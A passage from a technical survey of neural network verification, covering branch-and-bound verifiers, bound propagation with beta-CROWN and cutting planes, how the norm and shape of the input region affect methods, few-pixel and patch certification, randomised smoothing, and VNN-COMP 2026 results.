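In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) described verification as branch and bound and showed that several existing methods were special cases of it. The procedure needs a rule for splitting a case, a way to bound the margin in each case, and a rule for choosing which case to examine next. It discards a case once the lower bound on the margin is positive. If no cases remain, the property holds. If it finds an input with a margin of zero or less, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

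In the running example, a proof needs a bound below 2.5. The following steps split on the signs of z1 and z2 and bound each case with straight lines.

| Case | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | None (proved) |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | None (proved) |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | None (proved) |

After the first split, one half is proved without further splitting, because h1 is zero there and h2 is at most 2. In the other half, h1 equals z1, but h2 still has its loose upper line, so the bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Splitting that half on z2 completes the proof, with three final cases. The MILP solver with M = 2 went through the same five steps, since MILP solvers also use branch and bound.

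Bunel and colleagues described two SMT-based tools in the same terms and added their own variant, BaBSB.

| Method | How it splits | How it bounds | How it looks for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Splits a ReLU after repeated repairs | Allows h any value from max(0, z) to its upper limit | Repairs violated ReLUs |
| Planet | Fixes ReLUs as active or inactive | Uses triangles, built once for the whole region | Waits until it has fixed every ReLU |
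| BaBSB | Halves the range of one input | Uses triangles, rebuilt for every case | Samples random points in each case |

Reluplex's relaxation is the loosest of the three. Over the whole square, it allows h1 + h2 to reach 4, while the triangles allow at most 3.

Splitting on neurons in a ReLU network has to end, because the network is linear once every unstable neuron has a fixed state. Splitting has no guaranteed end in a sigmoid network, because no finite number of splits makes the network linear.

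### Splitting inputs or neurons

Halving an input range is the other natural way to split. In the half of the square where x1 ≤ 0, the straight-line bound on h1 + h2 is 4/3, which is a proof. In the other half, z1 and z2 each lie between −1 and 2, so the upper line becomes 2·(z + 1)/3 and

h1 + h2 ≤ 4·(x1 + 1)/3 ≤ 8/3

Halving the range of x2 as well makes one neuron stable in each quarter and lowers the bound to 5/2. That still isn't a proof, because the guaranteed margin is exactly zero. Halving either input's range once more lowers the bound to at most 7/3. Input splitting therefore needs five final cases here, compared with three for neuron splitting.

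The bound falls only if the verifier recomputes the neurons' ranges for each case. With the original lines, the bound is x1 + 2, which stays at 3 on any piece that touches the edge x1 = 1, however small. Bunel and colleagues tested a variant that splits neurons as Planet does and uses the same triangles, but rebuilds them after every split. This rebuilding made it perform much better than Planet on the ACAS Xu networks.

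Rebuilding made BaBSB slower per case, averaging 1.81 seconds compared with 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. It solved 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours.

Whether the verifier split inputs or neurons made little difference on these five-input networks, but which input it split mattered more. BaBSB uses Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound to estimate the effect of each possible halving and picks the best one. This cut the number of cases by about a factor of ten compared with always halving the longest side.

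Input splitting is a poor choice for images, because halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would give 2^784 cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only neuron splits, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) develops a neuron-splitting strategy for convolutional networks with many inputs.

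The verifier must also choose which neuron to split. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the same estimates to shortlist a few candidates, then computes actual bounds for them. On one set of 100 CIFAR-10 problems in *Beta-CROWN*, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

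### Learning from false alarms

In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from model checking, a failed proof determines what to refine. The verifier first analyses a simplified model of the system and checks any violation it finds against the real system. A real violation ends the search, while a spurious one shows where the model is too loose.

In the running example, the triangles allow a spurious violation at (1, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 1.5 instead of 1. The two neurons are off by the same amount, so it is reasonable to split either. After the split on z1, the half with z1 ≥ 0 has a new spurious violation at (1, 1), where h1 = 2 is correct but the relaxation allows h2 = 1 instead of 0. Only neuron 2 is wrong now, so the verifier should split it next.

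CEGAR-Marabou applies the same idea to its merged neurons, and separates some of them again when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Interval arithmetic provides less information for refinement, because its worst case for the example doesn't correspond to any single input that the verifier could check.

### How beta-CROWN keeps track of splits

Ordinary bound propagation uses only part of the information in a split. It can replace an inactive neuron's output with zero, but it ignores that z ≤ 0 also restricts the inputs. LP solvers can use this restriction, but they are slow on large networks. *Beta-CROWN* adds the restriction to bound propagation by giving each split condition a multiplier β ≥ 0.

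Take the case where both neurons are inactive, and suppose a later neuron needs an upper bound on x1. Ordinary propagation returns 1. But z1 and z2 are both at most zero in this case, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only increase a quantity:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2 = (1 − β1 − β2)·x1 − (β1 − β2)·x2

The bound is still 1 when both multipliers are 0, but it falls to 1/2 when both are 1/4 and to 0, the exact maximum, when both are 1/2. The verifier improves the multipliers by gradient steps, as alpha-CROWN does with the slopes. If the neurons' ranges are fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as an LP that includes the split conditions.

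The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 ranges only from 0.25 to 1. The two neurons then can't both be inactive, since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is positive. If the verifier examines that case anyway, h1 + h2 is zero, and with both multipliers equal to β the bound becomes

h1 + h2 ≤ −2β·x1 ≤ −0.5·β

The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can conclude that the case is empty. Plain CROWN can't detect empty cases, so branch and bound with CROWN is complete only if an LP solver checks for them.

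### Relating several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains a group of neurons jointly. kPoly, one of the first tools of this kind, computes joint constraints on small groups of ReLUs in the same layer. For a pair of ReLUs, it also bounds the sum and difference of their inputs.

In the running example, treating the neurons jointly gains nothing if we know only that z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, because those ranges include the impossible pair z1 = z2 = 2. The extra bounds are that z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 also lie between −2 and 2. They reduce the square of possible pairs to the diamond from the star-set example. In each of the diamond's four quarters, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so the joint convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains all the true values) gives the exact bound h1 + h2 ≤ 2 without a split.

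*Beta-CROWN* compares this approach with branch and bound on 1,000 images per network. The table shows verified accuracy and average time for two of the convolutional networks. PRIMA is a later multi-neuron method.

| Method | Small MNIST network | Large CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 15.8% (3 s) | 42.1% (43 s) |
| kPoly | 34.7% (477 s) | 45.9% (346 s) |
| PRIMA | 59.8% (42 s) | 48.3% (176 s) |
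| Beta-CROWN with branch and bound | 72.7% (7 s) | 51.6% (15 s) |
| Upper limit, from an attack | 73.2% | 55.0% |

The multi-neuron methods clearly improve on single-neuron bounds, but splitting many times with a looser, faster bound did better on both networks. Some of the figures come from other papers, so the times are only roughly comparable. MN-BaB, the tool from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, combines the two techniques by adding multi-neuron constraints to the bounding step of branch and bound.

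### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any solution of the exact integer program. In the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is a cut because it excludes the relaxed point h1 = h2 = 1.5 but nothing that the network can produce. MILP solvers generate cuts automatically, so they need little or no branching on some hard problems.

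Bound propagation could use only restricted kinds of cuts until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, introduced GCP-CROWN. It accepts linear constraints on neurons from any layers, and on the 0-or-1 variables that represent their states. Each cut has a multiplier, just like a split in beta-CROWN. For the cut above and a β between 0 and 1,

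h1 + h2 ≤ (1 − β)·(h1 + h2) + 2β ≤ (1 − β)·3 + 2β = 3 − β

Any β above 0.5 proves robustness, and β = 1 gives the exact bound.

The MILP solver CPLEX generates the cuts, with its own branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. Every cut holds for the whole input region, so it remains valid in every branch-and-bound subproblem. The table compares four approaches on 100 problems for one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem.

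| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with an LP solver (BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| MILP solver with alpha-CROWN's neuron ranges | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

Beta-CROWN was faster than the LP-based method because it could examine far more branches per second. GCP-CROWN kept that speed, and its cutting planes removed about 99% of the branches. In a harder set of 30 problems, an attack had already found violations in three, so at most 27 could be proved. GCP-CROWN proved 23, while the version of alpha,beta-CROWN that won the 2021 competition proved 11.

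Generating cuts with a MILP solver is difficult for very large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. In the running example, proving the case where neuron 1 is inactive gives the constraint a1 ≥ 1. If the proved case had also required neuron 5 to be active, the constraint would be a1 + (1 − a5) ≥ 1. Such a constraint is the arithmetic form of a learned clause. Unlike a classical cut, it can remove real network behaviour, but only behaviour that the search has already shown to be harmless. BICCOS could solve benchmarks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

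### Pruning and search order in recent work

Clip-and-Verify shrinks the region that still needs checking. The first bound in the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, is below 2.5 wherever x1 < 0.5, so the verifier can discard that part of the square and recompute the ranges for x1 from 0.5 to 1. Both neurons' inputs then lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, and h1 + h2 is at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. Two rounds of bounding prove the property without splitting any neuron.

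Clip-and-Verify does this inside both input and neuron splitting. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the alpha,beta-CROWN team reports that it reduced both problem size and total running time by more than 50% on networks that certify the stability of a controller (Lyapunov functions). The team's description doesn't give the number of test problems.

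Other work changes the order in which the verifier examines the cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks them by how far the bound is from a proof and by how many splits they have had, since a bad bound after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. One version always takes the highest-ranked case, while the other sometimes takes a lower-ranked one, especially early in the search, to avoid getting stuck in an unpromising part.

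Oliva's greedy version was up to 81 times faster than the ordinary branch and bound that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, but the median speedup was only 2.2, and on one problem Oliva was about 50 times slower. The tests covered 690 robustness problems on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. As expected, the gains were largest on problems with a counterexample, because finding one ends the search, while a proof has to cover every case regardless of the order.

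The order in which cases are examined can still affect a proof if the bounds improve during the search. GCP-CROWN examines the easiest cases first, the opposite of Oliva's order, so that CPLEX has time to produce stronger cuts for the hard ones.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that saves time by skipping cases. Along a sequence of splits, the margin's lower bound usually rises until it becomes positive. An ordinary search computes the bound after each split, while BMiner estimates where it will become positive and goes there directly. For example, if the first split raises the bound from −2.1 to −1.6, the same rate of improvement would make it positive after five splits in total, so BMiner can make the next four at once. It still has to check the opposite side of every split along the way.

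The bound can drop after a split because alpha,beta-CROWN may find worse slopes. Between 72% and 99% of the paths had no drop, depending on the network. A wrong estimate makes verification slower but doesn't make the result unsound. On 500 problems, the better version of BMiner cut the average running time by 17% to 29% compared with alpha,beta-CROWN, depending on the network. The largest reduction on a single problem was 44.7%, and the worst result was a slowdown of 16.7%.

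Ren and colleagues also tested Oliva on the same five networks, and the ranking differs from the one in the Oliva paper.

| Tool | Solved, of 690 problems (Oliva paper) | Proved, of 500 problems (BMiner paper) | Counterexamples, of the same 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 539 (greedy version) | 284 | 44 |
| Alpha,beta-CROWN | 307 | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner (better version) | Not tested | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found many more counterexamples in the second study, but alpha,beta-CROWN proved many more properties. The two studies used different sets of problems, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs using their own baseline tool. Both studies ran the tools on eight-core CPU machines, although alpha,beta-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so neither is good evidence of how the tools compare on the hardware people normally use.

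Branch and bound can also split on whether a neuron's input rises or falls between two runs of the network, which is how Fukuda and colleagues verify global robustness. In the running example, inputs that differ by at most 0.1 gave a bound of 0.4 on the change in the margin, twice the true maximum. Let Δ stand for the change from one run to the other. If z1 and z2 both rise, h1 + h2 can rise by at most Δz1 + Δz2 = 2·Δx1, which is at most 0.2. If only one rises, the limit is still 0.2 because the other neuron's output doesn't increase. The remaining case and the limits on a fall work the same way, so the splits give the exact bound of 0.2. The method remains incomplete because, within each case, a neuron's output may change by any amount between zero and the change in its input.

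### What current verifiers consist of

Ladner and colleagues include each team's description of its tool for the 2026 competition. The following table uses those descriptions to classify the 13 tools by the six reduction families and five reasoning strategies. The descriptions are short, so a tool may also use techniques that its team didn't mention.

| Tool | Reduction families | Reasoning strategies |
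|---|---|---|
| Alpha,beta-CROWN | Layerwise propagation; MILP for smaller networks | Linear approximation, mathematical optimisation, constraint reasoning, iterative refinement |
| ACT | Abstract interpretation | Constraint reasoning, iterative refinement |
| Agate | Layerwise propagation | Interval arithmetic, iterative refinement |
| Bright | Layerwise propagation; MILP for some cases | Linear approximation, mathematical optimisation, constraint reasoning, iterative refinement |
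| CORA | Abstract interpretation (zonotopes) | Linear approximation, iterative refinement |
| NeuralSAT | SAT/LP encoding; abstract interpretation | Constraint reasoning, linear approximation, iterative refinement |
| nnenum | Layerwise propagation (exact star sets); abstract interpretation | Constraint reasoning, linear approximation, iterative refinement |
| NNV | Layerwise propagation (exact star sets); abstract interpretation | Linear approximation, iterative refinement |
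| n2v | Layerwise propagation (exact star sets); abstract interpretation | Constraint reasoning, interval arithmetic, linear approximation |
| PyRAT | Abstract interpretation (zonotopes) | Linear approximation, iterative refinement |
| SobolBox | Discretisation (the closest match) | Constraint reasoning |
| SuperSimple | Layerwise propagation | Linear approximation, mathematical optimisation |
| Vibecheck | Layerwise propagation; abstract interpretation; MILP | Linear approximation, mathematical optimisation, constraint reasoning, iterative refinement |

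Seven of the 13 tools combine at least two reduction families, and all but SobolBox use at least two strategies. Ten use iterative refinement. The original classification assigned each work to a single family, which no longer fits most of these tools, but the labels are still useful for describing a tool's components.

The component that produces a verdict can depend on the problem. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time. NNV starts with a loose approximation, tries a tighter one if that fails, and uses exact star sets last. The label "abstract interpretation" would therefore describe only some of NNV's proofs.

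None of the five strategies covers searching for counterexamples, even though a "violated" verdict often comes from such a search. SuperSimple, Agate and n2v search using attacks, and NNV uses simulations. The strategies also don't cover conformal prediction, a statistical method that NNV and n2v can use, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Vibecheck combines the most families of methods. It includes bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver, optimised slopes and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. Its developers built it in two months, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write the code, and it came second in the competition. SuperSimple is deliberately minimal. It runs an attack, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if they fail. Its author entered it partly to show which benchmark problems need nothing more complicated.

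## How does the shape of the input region decide which method works?

A verification method can fail on one input region and succeed on another with the same centre and radius. The norm limits how far each neuron's value can move, and the number of inputs that can change affects how a verifier should split the problem. Some regions, such as a small patch that may appear anywhere in an image, consist of many separate pieces.

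### Bounding a linear function over a ball

Bound propagation produces a linear function of the inputs, a·x + b, that never exceeds the margin in the region. The verifier then needs the minimum of that function over the region, a step that *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) calls concretisation. For an Lp ball of radius ε around x0, a formula gives the exact answer:

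minimum of a·x + b = a·x0 + b − ε·‖a‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖a‖q is the dual norm of the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues define it as the largest value of a·y for any y whose Lp norm is at most 1. For example, the function 3·x1 − 4·x2 has these minima over balls of radius 1 around (0, 0):

| Ball | Dual norm | Minimum | Point where the function reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | −7 | (−1, 1) |
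| L2 | L2 | −5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| L1 | L-infinity | −4 | (0, 1) |

In the L1 ball, the worst change puts the whole budget on the input with the largest coefficient. The difference between the norms grows with the number of inputs. If each of 784 pixels has a coefficient of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the function can fall by at most 0.784 in the L-infinity ball, 0.028 in the L2 ball and 0.001 in the L1 ball.

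The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, so a verifier doesn't have to run an optimisation over the ball, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes. It still holds after neuron splitting, because the multipliers that *Beta-CROWN* adds for each split only change the coefficients inside the norm and the constant outside it. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) applies the formula to several inputs that all receive the same perturbation by combining their coefficients before taking the norm.

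Other regions need their own rule for finding the worst case. For example, when an attacker may replace words with synonyms, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* uses dynamic programming to find the worst combination of replacements. The rest of the bound propagation stays the same.

### One network, three norms

In the running example, the coefficients of z1 and z2 all have absolute value 1, so over a unit ball around (0, 0) each has a maximum of 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. Interval arithmetic adds the maxima of z1 and z2. The straight-line method gives x1 plus one of these maxima, and x1 is at most 1 in all three balls.

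| Unit ball | Highest z1 or z2 | Interval bound on h1 + h2 | Straight-line bound | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The exact maximum is 2 on all three balls because each contains the point (1, 0). A proof needs a bound below 2.5, so neither method succeeds on the L-infinity ball, only the straight-line method succeeds on the L2 ball, and both succeed on the L1 ball.

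A tool that accepts only boxes loses this advantage because it has to enclose the ball in the smallest box around it. That box is the same square for all three norms, so the tool's bounds are always 4 and 3. The loss grows with the number of inputs n because, as Chiu and colleagues point out, the corners of the box around an L2 ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a certificate for L2 balls has to cover a box. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) multiplies the box's half-width ε by √n to get the radius of an L2 ball that contains it. In the running example, h1 + h2 changes at a rate of at most 2 in the L2 norm. This gives the exact bound of 2 on the L2 ball but 2·√2, or about 2.83, on the square.

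Even with the right dual norm, bound propagation can perform poorly on L2 balls because it bounds each hidden neuron separately. SDP-CROWN corrects this weakness. On a convolutional MNIST network with an L2 radius of 0.3, SDP-CROWN verified 81.5% of images. GCP-CROWN verified only 19.5%, even though Chiu and colleagues had added the L2 constraint to the integer program that generates its cuts.

You can't predict these results from the norm labels in surveys. Meng and colleagues give all five semidefinite works only the L-infinity label, whereas Chiu and colleagues call semidefinite relaxation the preferred approach for L2. Li and colleagues also report that, among complete methods, those that move from one linear piece of the network to the next work better for L2 balls, while other forms of branch and bound work better for L-infinity balls.

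### Norms in an integer program

A MILP tool writes the region as constraints on the inputs. An L-infinity ball needs only a lower and an upper limit for each one. For the unit L1 ball in the running example, the tool can add two variables, d1 and d2:

- d1 ≥ x1 and d1 ≥ −x1
- d2 ≥ x2 and d2 ≥ −x2
- d1 + d2 ≤ 1

These constraints are still linear, which is why Liu and colleagues describe L-infinity and L1 as common choices. An L2 ball needs the quadratic constraint x1² + x2² ≤ 1, which is convex but must be supported by the solver. MIPVerify minimises the distance instead of limiting it. A limit on the number of changed pixels needs a 0-or-1 variable for each pixel, in addition to those for the unstable neurons.

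The norm also affects the constant M in the ReLU encoding. The first relaxed bound on h1 + h2 was 1 + M, and the smallest valid M is 2 for L∞, √2 for L2 and 1 for L1. The solver therefore proves robustness on the L2 and L1 balls without branching, provided it doesn't compute M from the enclosing square.

### How many inputs can vary?

Suppose a known pattern fixes x2 at 1 in the running example, while x1 ranges from −1 to 1. Then z1 = x1 + 1 is never negative and z2 = x1 − 1 is never positive, so both neurons are stable. The sum h1 + h2 equals x1 + 1, and interval arithmetic, straight lines and exact analysis all give a maximum of 2. But fixing an input doesn't always stabilise the neurons. If x2 is 0 instead, both remain unstable, although their ranges are half as wide as on the full square.

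Splitting an input also becomes less useful as more inputs can vary. If a neuron has five inputs with equal ranges and weights of equal size, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a tenth. With 784 such inputs, the same split narrows it by only 1/1,568. Splitting a neuron, by contrast, removes the relaxation at that neuron no matter how many pixels feed into it. This is a second reason, besides the number of cases, why input splitting suits the aircraft networks but not images.

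Exact reachability also benefits when fewer inputs vary, because the region then divides into fewer linear pieces. If only one input varies, each first-layer neuron changes sign at most once, so a first layer of n neurons divides the region into at most n + 1 pieces.

Which method works depends on the number of independent changes, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels that change. Brightening a picture changes every pixel, but if they all rise by the same amount t, the region has only one free input. A verifier can then add a linear layer that computes the picture from t, as long as no pixel reaches its upper limit. Enclosing the brightened versions of a 784-pixel picture in a box would give 784 free inputs, because a box lets each pixel vary independently.

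### A patch in an unknown position

In a patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in a small area of the picture to any values. If the verifier knows where the patch is, the input region is a single box in which only the patch's pixels vary. But the attacker usually chooses the position. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 32 × 32 picture in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so a proof has to cover 784 boxes.

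Larger boxes can cover several patch positions at once. A 6 × 6 square contains four positions of the 5 × 5 patch, and 196 such squares cover all 784 positions. But each larger box also allows changes that no 5 × 5 patch could make, and the network may not be robust to them.

Few-pixel changes create many more cases because the pixels don't have to be adjacent. There are 306,936 ways to choose two of 784 pixels and, according to *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. Letting every pixel vary would cover all these cases, but the region would then contain every possible picture.

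### Covering the few-pixel cases

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, a verifier for this problem, at the programming conference SPLASH (2023). Calzone uses covering designs. A covering design is a collection of pixel sets, called blocks, such that every possible choice of changed pixels lies inside at least one block.

For two changed pixels, a simple covering takes the 28 rows of an MNIST picture and joins every pair of rows into a block of 56 pixels. Any two pixels lie together in some block, so 378 blocks cover all 306,936 pairs. Calzone works as follows:

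1. It chooses a covering and checks each block with a fast, incomplete verifier, letting all the block's pixels vary.
2. If a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and checks those.
3. If a block fails and is already as small as the number of pixels allowed to change, an integer program decides the case.

Large blocks reduce the number of checks but fail more often. Calzone tests sample blocks of each size to estimate their success rate and running time, then chooses the sizes with the lowest expected total time. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents Calzone's successor, CoVerD, which can mix blocks of different sizes in its first covering.

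Both tools let every pixel in a block change at once, even if the specification allows only two changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, computed bounds that account for this limit. Suppose changing each of four pixels could lower a linear function by up to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A box allows all four changes, for a total fall of 1.1. If only two pixels may change, the function can fall by at most 0.8, the sum of the two largest contributions.

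The set of few-pixel changes is not convex, but a linear function has the same minimum on a set and on its convex hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the hull is the part of the full box inside a stretched L1 ball. In the running example, if only one input may change from 0, the hull is the unit L1 ball, so both simple methods give the exact bound of 2. The tighter bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

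FocusBranch also splits on which pixels change. With five changes allowed, it can consider 784 cases, each specifying one changed pixel and letting any four others change. If the bounds prove all 784 cases, the proof is complete. If a case fails, it specifies a second changed pixel. FocusBranch can also use covering designs, and it samples both approaches before choosing how to start.

Deng and colleagues tested 740 problems with five changed pixels and a 30-minute limit each, excluding pictures for which they already knew an adversarial example. FocusBranch proved 641, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD. Part of the gain came from processing many cases together on the GPU, especially for convolutional networks, where FocusBranch rarely began by naming individual pixels. The problem still becomes hard quickly as more pixels change. With six,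 FocusBranch proved only 4 of 47 problems for one network that classifies pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested only three changed pixels on ten pictures and proved four of the five eligible ones.

### Defences that hide the patch

Certified patch defences avoid much of this work by changing how the system classifies a picture. One type compares predictions on partly masked copies:

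1. The designer chooses masks so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them.
2. Certification checks that the clean picture gets the correct class under every mask.
3. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it produces the same masked picture as before, which still gets the correct class.
4. If the system's prediction for the unmasked picture is wrong, it disagrees with the prediction under that mask, and the system can raise a warning.

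For the 5 × 5 patch, 49 masks of 8 × 8 pixels, placed four pixels apart, cover all 784 possible patch positions. Running the network 49 times is then enough to certify a picture, without computing bounds on any neuron. *CertMask* (2025) constructs mask sets that provably cover every position, but it requires a known patch size.

The argument above fails if even one masked copy of the clean picture gets the wrong class. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which can still certify detection for some of these pictures.

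Other defences aim to return the correct class despite the patch, often by voting. Suppose a classifier labels 32 overlapping strips of an image, each four pixels wide (the last few wrap around the edge), and each label counts as one vote. A five-pixel-wide patch can touch at most eight strips. It can switch each of their votes from the correct class to a rival, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. Larger patches touch more strips, so the correct class needs a larger lead. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), earlier voting methods could not certify any ImageNet pictures once the patch size reached 96 pixels.

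*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to pictures with several correct labels. Its certification procedure takes a list of allowed patch regions and computes the worst possible prediction quality. It needs the true labels, so it can evaluate a defence on test data but can't certify new pictures. In all these defences, the guarantee covers the complete system, including its masks or votes, but the underlying network may still be easy to fool.

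### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which also changes the classifier, is the main way to certify L2 robustness for large networks. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when random noise, usually Gaussian, is added to the input. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so an L2 ball is the natural region for a guarantee.

Let pA be a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common class under noise, and pB an upper bound for its strongest rival. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, gives the certified radius as

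r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula describes the worst case, in which the two classes have flat boundaries at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by r then lowers Φ⁻¹ of the first probability by r/σ and raises that of the second by the same amount. The prediction is safe until the two meet. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

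Certification only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture. But sampling makes the guarantee probabilistic and limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to classify.

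According to Li and colleagues, the best smoothing methods by August 2022 certified 45% of ImageNet test images for an L2 radius of 1 and 30.4% for a radius of 2. They also explain that these results don't carry over to L-infinity balls because the usual conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.0026, about two-thirds of one brightness step.

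More recent work tries to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linearised model of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Its CIFAR-10 results are for L1 balls. With uniform noise and a radius of 1, it reports 85.0% certified accuracy, compared with 59.4% for a 2020 method. When the network had not been trained on noisy images, the older method reached only 10.4%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The two guarantees may not be equally strong, because sampling gives a confidence bound for the network itself, while a linearised model supports the same guarantee only if the certificate accounts for its approximation error.

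## What do competitions and comparative studies show about which methods solve which properties?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. In 2026, tools from several families solved nearly all the ACAS Xu problems, which have preset ranges and only five inputs. The two leading tools were much more clearly ahead of the rest on problems with norm balls around images. A separate study ran verifiers with their default settings and found that the best tool changed with the image dataset, the activation function and the radius.

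### How the 2026 competition worked

Eleven teams entered 13 tools, since Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two. The organisers ran the tools on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems, each with its own network, specification and time limit. The 24 benchmarks that received votes from at least half of the participants went into the regular track, and the other six went into an extended track.

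Ladner and colleagues explain that every team chose from three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost the same to rent. One type has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer processors. The time limits for a benchmark's problems normally total at most six hours, so each of safeNLP's 1,080 problems has a limit of only 20 seconds.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, which includes a "violated" verdict without a valid counterexample. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. Tools get no bonus for speed. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool scores 100, and they count a negative total as zero.

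### The placings and what lies behind them

The table gives the results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha,beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
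| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

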